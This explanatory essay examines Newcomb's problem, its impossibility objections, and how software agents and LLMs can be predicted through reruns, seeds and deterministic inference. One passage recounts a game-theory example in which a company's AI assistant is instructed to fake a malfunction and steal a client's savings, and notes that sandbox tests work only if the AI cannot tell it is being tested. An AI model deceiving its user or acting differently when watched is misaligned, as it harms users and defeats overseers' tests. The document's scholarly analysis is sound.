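# Newcomb's Problem for Software Agents: Which Impossibility Objections Still Hold

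## What is Newcomb's problem, and why has it been called impossible?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In it, someone must make a choice after a reliable predictor has acted on a prediction of that choice. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about the right answer ever since, and a persistent minority has held that the question deserves no answer because the situation could never arise.

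Nearly all of this discussion has assumed a human chooser, and many of the doubts are about predicting people. But the operator of a software agent (a decision-making system that runs on a computer) can copy it, run it again from the same state and read its code. Whether the old reasons for dismissing the problem apply to such an agent depends on exactly what those reasons were, which in turn depends on the details of the puzzle.

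### The boxes and the forecast

Two boxes stand in front of you. One holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; otherwise, it left that box empty. Nothing you do now will change what the boxes contain. You know these rules and that the predictor has usually been right about other people, but you do not know its forecast about you.

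| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick described a chooser with "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers who quantify the predictor's accuracy tend to pick 90 or 95 percent.

The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly leave with $1,000,000 if you take only the opaque box and $1,000 if you take both.

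The argument for two-boxing is based on timing: the predictor has already set the contents of the boxes. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the state of the world, and it seems foolish to turn down a dominant option.

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his *Scientific American* column for March 1974, Martin Gardner gave his readers' letters to Nozick for comment. Of the first 148 that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Five proposed some form of cheating. The other 17 rejected the question. Thirteen of them thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four said the predictor cannot exist because assuming one leads to a logical contradiction. Many one-boxers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor.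 Nozick thought this too simple, because a convinced two-boxer expects to find the opaque box empty and still thinks it best to take both.

### Two theories of choice

Decision theorists have since tied the two arguments to two general theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one with the highest expected value given that you perform it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it is the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. To calculate expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

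Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice, given the choice made. If money measures value, the EDT sums are:

- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0
- Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

With R at 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The two are equal when R is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. EDT favours one-boxing above that threshold, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one.

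The CDT calculation does not use R. Let p be your probability, before you choose, that the million is in the opaque box. Your choice has no effect on the contents, so p is the same whether you take one box or two. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. CDT therefore favours two-boxing however accurate the predictor is, and the theories disagree at every accuracy above 0.5005.

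In Gardner's column, Nozick explained why someone might leave R out with a story about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. Only one of the two carried a gene that kills in the mid-thirties and also produces a scholarly temperament. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice changes what he should believe about who his father is, but not who his father is. Two-boxers likewise think that their choice is evidence about whether the million is in the box but has no effect on whether it is there.

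Nozick cautioned that a clear case cannot settle a hard one merely by resembling it, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. One-boxers can also reply that people who take one box leave much richer on average. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote in, objected that this compares the average winnings of two groups, when the chooser needs to compare two options open to one person. The two sides still disagree over roughly this point.

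### What a genuine case requires

A high success rate is not enough to produce this conflict. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists thirteen conditions for a real instance of the problem. Most are uncontroversial. For example, the predictor must belong to the physical world and cannot see the future directly, and the chooser must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Otherwise, deliberation might influence the forecast, and CDT too could favour one-boxing. (Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to resolve on one box while the predictor was still watching, then hope to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that this underestimated the predictor.) Neal's list also specifies human choosers and leaves AI systems for separate treatment. Two of the conditions matter more than the rest.

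One requirement is that the predictor be right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take both. Suppose that 95 in every 100 people take both boxes. A predictor that always forecast two-boxing would be right 95 percent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, and the one-boxers would all get nothing. Its accuracy would give nobody a reason to take one box. The EDT calculation therefore has to use the predictor's accuracy for each choice, because overall accuracy can hide a large difference between the two.

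The other condition is that the chooser has no inside knowledge. Nothing she knows while deliberating should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given the act she chooses. Neal means this to cover everything she knows, including the city she lives in, a headache, a course in decision theory she hated, or a leaning toward one box that she notices halfway through deliberating. The condition matters because EDT uses the chooser's own probabilities, conditional on all she knows. If the predictor has been right about other people 90 percent of the time, she can assign 90 percent to her own case only if she has no reason to treat it as different from theirs.

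A game-show story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal examines, shows how easily a case with a very accurate predictor can fail to be Newcomb's problem. An oracle with a 99 percent record interviews a contestant and asks her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Her classmates in the audience have just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box, so she knows that philosophy students tend to take both. She also knows that the oracle had nothing else to go on. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and EDT and CDT agree that she should take both boxes.

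Higher accuracy makes the condition easier to satisfy. If the predictor fails with one person in ten, you may well suspect that you are an exception, but that is much harder to believe if it fails with one in ten thousand. Neal also accepts probabilities within a small margin of R. No real predictor could match R exactly, so an objection that relied on an exact match would prove very little.

Nozick thought it crucial that R be close to 1, and presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do. At 0.6, the expected value under EDT is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both, so anyone who accepts EDT should take one. The conflict between the theories, at least, does not require a near-perfect predictor.

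### Five ways to call it impossible

An impossibility objection is an argument that Newcomb's problem should be dismissed because nothing could meet all its conditions. Critics have given five main reasons for this claim, and they differ enough that answering one may not answer the others.

**No real predictor could be this good.** Neal quotes three philosophers who raise this objection and disagrees with them. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" fully satisfies the problem's natural specification. Arif Ahmed wrote in 2014 that a version with a 90 percent accurate predictor describes a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez rejected the real-life examples others had proposed and asked for a fully described case, including an explanation of how a rational chooser could come to hold the required probabilities.

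These claims differ greatly in strength. Ahmed's would make the problem remote from practice but not incoherent, and a single good example would answer Bermúdez's challenge. To justify dismissing the problem, an objector has to show that nothing could predict choices with an accuracy above 0.5005 while also meeting the conditions of equal accuracy and no inside knowledge. Evidence that near-perfect prediction is unattainable is not nearly enough to show this. George Fredericks, a physicist who wrote to Gardner, argued that the predictor would have to gather information faster than light to know every signal about to reach your eyes. If he was right, the predictor cannot know everything the chooser will see, but a predictor who is right nine times in ten may not need to.

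**The chooser could randomise.** If she tosses a coin to decide, it seems that no one could predict her choice. Nozick responded by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees a random choice. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, and he grants that a chooser with a truly unpredictable random device would have the kind of inside knowledge that a genuine case excludes. He does not think this defeats the problem, since choosers ordinarily have no reason to toss a coin. An objector who disagrees must show that choosers would have both the means and a reason to randomise, and that EDT and CDT do not conflict in any version of the problem that allows randomising.

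**The chooser could predict the predictor and do the opposite.** Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, expresses this as a formula in which the choice is the opposite of the prediction, and the prediction is the same as the choice. Substituting the second statement into the first makes the choice the opposite of itself. Slezak compares this result to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

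The formula is a contradiction, but it assumes that the chooser can act on the forecast, which is hidden from her in the story. The objector therefore needs to show that she could work out the forecast herself. He also needs to show that choosers in general could do so, because a few contrary people would prove only that they themselves are unpredictable.

**Slezak's main objection is that the story mixes impossible features with ordinary causation.** He argues that no cause could produce the link the puzzle requires between the choice and the boxes' contents, yet philosophers reason about it as if it were an everyday case of cause and effect. He cites Richard Jeffrey, a leading decision theorist who had once taken the problem very seriously but by 2004 no longer considered it a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey compared such problems to Escher's staircase, on which a steady climb brings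 you back to where you began. Slezak concludes that neither choice is right, a position known as the "no-box" view.

The usual way to give the story a normal causal structure is to suppose that some earlier state of the chooser's brain causes both the forecast and the choice. Slezak replies that only the brain state at the moment of decision counts, and it comes too late to have caused the forecast. Any earlier state leaves a gap in which she might change her mind. This objection justifies dismissing the problem only if no ordinary chain of causes could carry enough information across that gap to put R above 0.5005.

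Slezak weakens his own case by proposing a laboratory version in the same paper. Electrodes on the scalp would pick up the brain activity that precedes a conscious decision by about 400 milliseconds, and a computer would fill the box in the interval. He writes that this would present "exactly the same choice problem", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no cause could supply the link between prediction and choice. Neal rejects the proposal because less than half a second between prediction and choice leaves no time to deliberate.

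**A predictable chooser has nothing to decide.** According to Neal, Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what a person should do if her character already determines what she will do, though he softened this for cases where the determination is less rigid. Some of Gardner's correspondents went further and argued that almost certain predictability rules out free will, and therefore choice. Nozick thought this hard to defend, because the predictor seems to be predicting choices. He added that predictability does not logically imply determinism. The objector has to show that predictability alone removes choice, even when the predictor's accuracy is only 0.9 or 0.6.

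## What makes a program easier to predict than a person?

Doubts about the predictor's accuracy are usually doubts about predicting people. Nobody can examine a brain closely enough to know what a person will do after an hour's thought, and physics may make this impossible. Neither obstacle applies to software, which suggests that Newcomb's problem could really arise for a program, even if it is far-fetched for people.

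In steps, the argument is:

1. The claim that no predictor could be accurate enough rests on facts about human brains. Nobody can measure a brain in full, physics may not allow anyone to copy one, and a reliable forecast of a considered choice would need such a copy.
2. These facts do not hold of a program on an ordinary digital computer. Whoever controls the computer can copy the program's code, memory and inputs exactly.
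3. Two runs of a program that start from the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers, end in the same choice.
4. Someone who runs the copy first can therefore fill the boxes before the original chooses, with an accuracy close to 1.
5. So the claim that no predictor could be accurate enough is false of such programs.

Step 3 holds for simple programs, barring hardware faults. How nearly it holds for large language models in practice is a question for measurement.

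Copying also helps with the two conditions that Neal thought mattered most in a genuine case, which are equal accuracy for both choices and no inside knowledge. A rerun predicts both choices equally well, and the copy has everything the program has in memory. That includes any software equivalent of a headache or a hated course in decision theory, so these give the program no reason to regard itself as an exception.

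### The barriers with people

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, concluded that because any of our memories may affect what we do, an accurate predictor would have to measure the relevant parts of the brain very precisely and then simulate the person's thinking on a powerful computer. Both steps are far beyond present technology. In his 2026 paper, Neal adds that an accuracy of 0.9999, for example, would require simulating the room as well, because someone's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation.

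In classical physics, all this would be possible in principle, because the predictor could measure every molecule as precisely as it liked. In quantum physics, however, the no-cloning theorem shows that no physical process can take a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. Measuring the original doesn't get around this limit, because a measurement yields only a little of the information in the state and destroys the rest.

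It is unclear whether the no-cloning theorem prevents human choices from being predicted, and *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) treats this as an open scientific question. Aaronson does not believe that the brain is a quantum computer, but he takes seriously the possibility that it amplifies microscopic events enough to change what a person does. If thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, predicting a person might not require an exact copy. Neal guesses that a close simulation is possible in principle but that, for some people, it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original.

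Aaronson also argues that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting everything about a person. You could choose one box or two based on whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even or odd number of letters. A reliable predictor would have to know that name, along with anything else you might have used instead. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after the computer science term for a problem whose solution could be used to solve every other problem in its class. On this view, a reliable predictor must contain a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of you.

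That argument is convincing for a predictor that is hardly ever wrong. It is much less convincing at an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.6, because few people would choose by counting the letters in a name, and a predictor can be wrong about those who do and still reach that accuracy. Some of the evidence comes from Aaronson himself, who once wrote a program that invited people to press the G and H keys in any order and guessed the next key from crude patterns in the earlier ones. It was regularly right about 70 percent of the time. He also cites a brain-scanning experiment by Soon and colleagues, who predicted which of two buttons a person would press, four or more seconds ahead, with about 60 percent success. Pressing keys on a whim is very different from deliberating over a million dollars, so neither figure estimates R in Newcomb's problem. But both are well over 0.5005, the accuracy above which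 EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

Neal thinks that statistics about groups could be enough to predict deliberate choices. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and cooking, and perhaps also in their first reactions to Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to church membership lists, library records or restaurant orders might be right 80 percent of the time without simulating anyone. The scheme needs only present technology, but Neal does not expect anyone to run it, partly because the predictor would have to gather data by convincing a sample of people that they faced the real problem.

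Even if the barriers are permanent, they rule out only near-perfect prediction of people, and the objector needs to rule out more than that. Software allows near-perfect prediction by ordinary means. Computer hardware obeys quantum physics too, but engineers design it so that anyone with access can read each bit without disturbing it. Neal accepts that duplicating the state of a digital chooser would be easy. Aaronson's argument about the childhood friend also applies to software, since a programmer could make a program's choice depend on any entry in its memory. But this doesn't prevent prediction, because the predictor can have the whole memory.

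### Three ways to predict a program

Suppose that this short program has to play Newcomb's problem:

```
def choose(big, small, misses, rng):
    if big < 10 * small:
        return "both boxes"
    if misses > 10:
        return "both boxes"
    if rng.random() < 0.05:
        return "both boxes"
    return "one box"
```

`big` and `small` are the two prizes. The program stores `misses`, the number of wrong predictions the predictor made in its last 100 games with other players. `rng` is a pseudo-random number generator, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 that look random. Its starting value, the seed, fixes the whole sequence. The program takes both boxes if the large prize is less than ten times the small one, or if the predictor has a poor record. Otherwise, it takes both one time in twenty, as decided by `rng`, and one box the rest of the time.

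The most direct way to predict a program is to run a copy of it first. The predictor gives the copy the same prize amounts, memory and seed as the original. With the usual prizes, four misses on record and a seed whose first number is 0.62, the copy takes one box. The original will do the same, so the predictor puts the million in the opaque box. With a seed whose first number is 0.03, the copy takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The forecast is right in both cases, though the choice looks random to anyone without the seed.

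Rerunning a program takes about as much computing as the original run. Aaronson notes that a predictor needs only slightly more power than its target, because a general simulator can reproduce any program that takes n² steps in about n^2.0001 steps. The time hierarchy theorem rules out a general simulator that could reproduce every such program in far fewer steps. The predictor must also finish before the original chooses. Neal suggests using a faster computer for the prediction, and an operator could also pause the original. Neal observes that one might gain the same time with a person by putting him in a strong gravitational field, which would slow his time relative to the predictor's.

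Reruns usually go wrong because something differs between the two runs. Suppose `misses` is 10 when the predictor makes the copy, and another wrong forecast raises it to 11 before the original plays. The copy reads 10 and may well take one box, while the original reads 11 and takes both. In a larger agent, a change in the clock or a web page between runs can have the same effect. For this reason, Neal's claim that a digital chooser could be predicted perfectly covers only choosers in an artificial environment, with no video or other outside input.

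An experimenter can also make a rerun less accurate on purpose. Neal pointed out in 2006 that a predictor might simulate people almost perfectly but have a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. These mistakes are equally likely for everyone, so no chooser has reason to think that she in particular can beat the game. She might have a reason if the mistakes happened whenever someone thought of a certain argument, and that would spoil the case. With a program, an experimenter could reverse one forecast in ten at random, which would make R 0.9 for both one-boxing and two-boxing.

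A predictor can also work from the code without running it. A minute's reading shows that, whatever its memory and seed, this program always takes both boxes if the large prize is less than ten times the small one. It also shows that, with the usual prizes and no more than ten misses, the program takes one box unless the first random number is below 0.05. Such a proof covers any number of cases at once, and the predictor needs to know only the relevant facts about the inputs.

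The work of proving what a program will do can rise steeply with the program's size, and often the predictor finds no proof. There are also mathematical limits on what any such analysis can establish about programs in general. Language models are hard to analyse for a more practical reason. Their behaviour comes from arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can look through these for a line like `if misses > 10`.

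One way to prove what a program will do takes very little computation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes it in an account of program equilibrium, a branch of game theory in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When two such programs play each other, comparing their source code is enough to establish what both will do. However, this method requires the full source code, and it fails against a program that behaves the same way but is written differently.

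The last method needs no code, only a record of what the program has done in similar situations. Out of 200 earlier choices with the usual prizes and a good predictor, this program would have taken one box about 190 times, so a forecast that it will take one box again will be right about 95 percent of the time. Most of the effort goes into collecting enough cases. The forecast fails when circumstances change in a way that the record does not cover. For example, the program takes both boxes every time once `misses` reaches 11, and the predictor could not have learned this from the 200 cases.

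A predictor who relies on the program's record will forecast one-boxing every time, so the forecast will be right whenever the program one-boxes and wrong whenever it two-boxes. The 95 percent figure also hides this difference in accuracy, which rules out a genuine Newcomb problem. The million is in the box whatever the program does, so EDT and CDT both favour taking both boxes. A predictor who has read the code but lacks the seed faces the same problem, which rerunning the program with the seed avoids.

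Aaronson's game with the G and H keys shows that people can also be predicted from their past behaviour. Programs are still easier to predict, because a tester can ask a program the same question thousands of times and erase its memory after each answer. A person remembers having answered the question and may answer differently the next time.

Trials of this kind are informative only if the program behaves the same way when it is being tested. Kovarik and colleagues assume that the agent cannot distinguish the simulation from reality, and they acknowledge that this can be a problem. The short program above cannot tell the difference, but a language model might detect something odd in its instructions. An exact replay contains no such clue, because its inputs are identical to those of the original run.

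### Who is in a position to predict?

Most people who deal with a program lack some of what they would need to rerun it. For a language model, Kovarik and colleagues list the architecture, the weights, the initial prompt (the text the model starts from) and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, or fragment of text. Some developers publish their models' weights, but a rerun also requires the other items.

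| Who | What they have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, running the agent on its own computers | Code, weights, inputs, memory, seed | Replay the actual choice, analyse the code, study past behaviour |
| Anyone who has downloaded open weights | The model, but not another user's prompt, memory or seed | Run the model on guessed inputs, analyse it, collect any number of trial choices |
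| An outsider who can only send queries | The agent's answers | Forecast from past behaviour |

A near-perfect predictor of someone else's agent is therefore likely to be the agent's developer or someone the developer has given access. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) give the example of Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI does its job, she and the company will split a profit of $50,000. But the company might have instructed it to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000, so Alice declines. To persuade her, the company shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, she can now hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and find out whether it would steal. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either cannot tell that it is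 being tested or cannot react to being tested.

Alice will not always pay for the test. If she did, the company would have no reason to cheat, and she would waste $7,000 each time. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the company cheats 7 percent of the time, and Alice tests the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. The test saves Alice $100,000 in 7 percent of cases, an average of $7,000, which is what it costs her. Cheating brings the company $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is the same as its honest share. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had kept away, and the company is $25,000 better off. (In another equilibrium, the company usually cheats and Alice never hires it.) Over a wide range of prices, a cheaper test would lead the company to cheat less but would not lead Alice to test more often.

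Alice makes her prediction in this example by paying to run an ordinary test. The company does not face Newcomb's problem, because it instructs the AI before Alice runs the test. Its choice causes the result she sees, so causal decision theory can recommend honesty. Only the AI could face Newcomb's problem here, and only if it still has a decision to make when it acts outside the test.

### Is this still the same problem?

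Kovarik and colleagues give the clearest case for studying software choosers. They worry that scenarios like Newcomb's may be incoherent, since nobody explains how the predictor makes its predictions, and that the scenarios are so unfamiliar that our intuitions about them may mislead us. They propose replacing the human chooser with an AI agent, by which they mean anything from a Python script to a hypothetical future system. One can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory and inspect its code, so the scenario can be "fully grounded in detail". This addresses the first worry, but they concede that the second remains. They cite earlier work by Conitzer and Oesterheld for the point that AI agents differ from people in being able to simulate one another.

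In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory, FDT, that recommends choosing as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. They compare the predictor and the chooser to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. Similarly, a perfect model of a deterministic agent always produces the agent's choice. If the model is imperfect or the agent is partly random, the connection is weaker but does not disappear. The connection does not depend on software being easy to copy, since their predictor might use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, but it is easiest to verify when the agent is a program that can be rerun.

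The main objection is that appealing to programs changes the subject. Neal agrees that someone could predict a digital chooser perfectly, and he finds the case interesting. But he insists that the standard problem is about how human beings should decide, and he doubts that the right answer for an AI is necessarily the right answer for a person. He thinks that even asking what an AI should choose may require settling questions that do not come up with people. One is whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial surroundings, are two conscious beings or one. Another is what to say about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors.

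Neal is right about what philosophers have mostly been discussing. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which impossibility claim we consider. Ahmed's claim was about real people, so facts about software don't affect it. Mackie's claim covered every conceivable situation. A program and its copy are a serious candidate for a counterexample to it if the specification he had in mind leaves open who is choosing, but not if it requires a human being. Rerunning the program provides the full description Bermúdez asked for. It also mostly explains how the chooser could hold the required probabilities, since the program can have accurate information about the copying and the predictor's record. The remaining question is whether a program counts as a rational chooser.

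Slezak claims that no ordinary cause could link the choice to the contents of the boxes, since the chooser might change her mind between the forecast and the choice. The software case weakens this objection more than any other. A copy of the program, run before the original chooses, goes through the same deliberation, including any changes of decision, and reaches the same final state. The starting state shared by both runs is an ordinary common cause of both choices. A forecast and a later choice can therefore be linked in this way, so if Slezak's objection holds for people, it must be because of something about people.

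This doesn't show how well anyone can predict people, which depends on evidence about people, such as the group differences Neal relies on. Nor can we assume that an answer for programs will carry over to people. Neal thinks the right choice depends on how the predictor works. He recommends taking both boxes when it uses statistics about groups, but argues for one box when it simulates the chooser's thoughts, partly because the chooser might then be the simulation. A rerun program is much closer to the simulated person than to the townspeople whose choices are predicted from their library records. So even if everyone agreed that the program should take one box, a two-boxer could consistently recommend that the Norwegians and Italians take both.

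## How accurately can today's AI agents be predicted?

Rerunning the short program from the last section with the same inputs and seed gives the same choice every time. A large language model is also a program, but it does billions of arithmetic operations for every word, usually on a server that handles many users at once. An agent built on one may also read websites and use other software before it decides. Only measurement can show how accurately a rerun predicts such an agent's choice, or how accurately anyone can predict it without a rerun.

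### From scores to a choice

A language model writes one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the process with a customer-support agent that has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. (Real models choose among tens of thousands.) The model gives these four the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

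probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j

At a temperature of 1, the four probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. At 0.5, the first rises to 87 percent, and at 2 it falls to 45 percent. The program then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. The program adds the selected token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

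This apparent randomness need not prevent prediction if the predictor has the seed. Hydari and Iqbal imagine two copies of a model with the same weights, text so far, rule for picking tokens and seed. The copies compute the same scores and probabilities and draw the same number, so they pick the same token. Their texts still match, so the same argument applies to every later token. The output is therefore a fixed function of the inputs, as long as both computers do the arithmetic in exactly the same way. At temperature zero, the program takes the token with the highest score, so the seed makes no difference.

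### Why identical requests diverge

The same request often produces different text even at temperature zero, because the arithmetic varies. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order changes the scores slightly.

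He showed that the main cause of this variation is the changing number of requests a server handles at once. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though nothing from other users' messages leaks into it. A common explanation had been that graphics chips (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. But when a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit.

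Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

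*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in requests run one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some 512-token answers matched completely. But once one token differed, the texts soon had little in common, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

Rounding only matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times on the same questions and recorded how much the token probabilities moved. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those between about 0.1 and 0.9 could shift noticeably. So an agent that strongly favours one box will favour it in the rerun too, but an agent that is nearly undecided might not. This could spoil a Newcomb problem, because an agent that can tell it is wavering has a reason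 to trust the forecast less than usual. Neal's conditions rule out that kind of inside knowledge.

The number of different completions overstates the problem for a predictor, because these experiments compared words, and a predictor only needs the rerun to end in the same choice. In the Feynman experiment, two runs would match in full less than 8 percent of the time, but the first disagreement was only about wording, since Queens is part of New York City.

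The same experiment also shows how noise can make a forecast much less accurate than it looks. If the 103rd token had settled the choice, with "Queens" standing for one box and "New York City" for both, a rerun without the fix would have forecast one-boxing 99.2 percent of the time, whatever the original run did. It would have been right about 99.2 percent of the runs that one-boxed but only 0.8 percent of those that two-boxed. The rounding in one run is independent of the rounding in the other, so a rerun is informative only about what the two runs share. An ordinary rerun could still be very accurate about both choices if agents had different instructions and memories and most of them leaned strongly one way or the other.

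Sharing the seed removes most of the disagreement that sampling would otherwise cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for customers to check that a provider ran the model it advertised. The verifier feeds the provider's text into its own copy of the model and uses the same seed to compute which token should have come next at each point. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched, with no attempt to make the arithmetic identical.

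That figure applies to one token at a time, given the same preceding text. If each token had an independent 2 percent chance of differing, two separately generated 100-token texts would match completely only 13 percent of the time. For a choice that takes a single token, 98 percent is a better guide to how accurately a rerun would predict it, although the top options are more likely to be nearly tied for a decision than for an average token.

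### The price of an exact replay

Keeping the arithmetic identical slows models down. In another of Thinking Machines Lab's tests, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* soon reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. SGLang also made sampling above temperature zero reproducible. It generates noise from the seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

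Gond and colleagues pointed out that one request for exact reproduction slows every other request in its batch. When one of eleven requests needed it, SGLang's output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their own system, LLM-42, relies on the fact that rounding rarely changes a token. It generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size so that the order of addition in the check never varies. If a token fails the check, the system corrects it, discards everything after it and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and output in the same test was 911 tokens a second.

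The most impressive results on exact replay come from a vendor's test of its own product. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets outsiders check a model's output by rerunning it. It reports that all 10,000 runs matched exactly on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, but that none matched between the H100 and the older A100. However, the H100–A100 comparison covered the model's scores as well as its text, and the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. Differences that small would change a choice only if the options were almost exactly tied, so a predictor with the wrong type of chip might still do very well.

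Dividing a model among several GPUs also changes the order of addition. *CertiSum* (2026) reports a test with 32 general-knowledge questions, each with a 64-token answer. A conventional deterministic setup gave the same answers whenever the conditions were the same, but three of the 32 answers changed when the questions ran in batches of four, and seven changed when those batches also ran across four GPUs. *CertiSum*'s method keeps the arithmetic the same across such layouts, and none of its answers changed.

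Exact replay is becoming more practical. DeepSeek built batch-invariant operations for its own model with very little loss of speed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) describe ways to get reproducible output from mostly standard software by giving every batch the same shape. But *BlockLock* reports that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility in practice, so a predictor who wants an exact replay needs an operator who has set up the server for it.

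### From one model call to a whole agent

An agent calls its model many times and acts in between. In each round, the model writes some text, the surrounding software interprets it as an action, such as a web search, and the result becomes part of the input to the next call. One different token can therefore send two runs down different paths. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, one run looks up the customer's order while another escalates the complaint to a human. They classify the sources of variation by where they enter the agent, and a predictor would have to deal with each of them:

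| What can differ between two runs | How an operator can keep it the same |
|---|---|
| Random draws | Use the same seed and make the draws in the same order |
| Arithmetic | Use the same type of chip, the same software and batch-invariant operations |
| Memory, retrieved documents and the list of available tools | Restore them from a saved copy |
| Websites, databases, clocks and people's replies | Record the responses and supply them again |
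| Retries and time limits | Fix the software version, its rules and its timing |

Recording is the most developed way to handle the outside world. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves every response from the model and its tools under a code computed from the exact request. When the same request comes up during a replay, it supplies the saved response. A strict mode stops at any step that would not repeat, such as reading the current time, and identifies that step.

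This reproduces a finished run partly by playing back the model's recorded responses. A predictor in Newcomb's problem must predict the choice before the original agent makes it, so it has no such responses to play back and must compute them. It could first run a copy of the agent with live tools, record what the tools return, and later give the original the same results.

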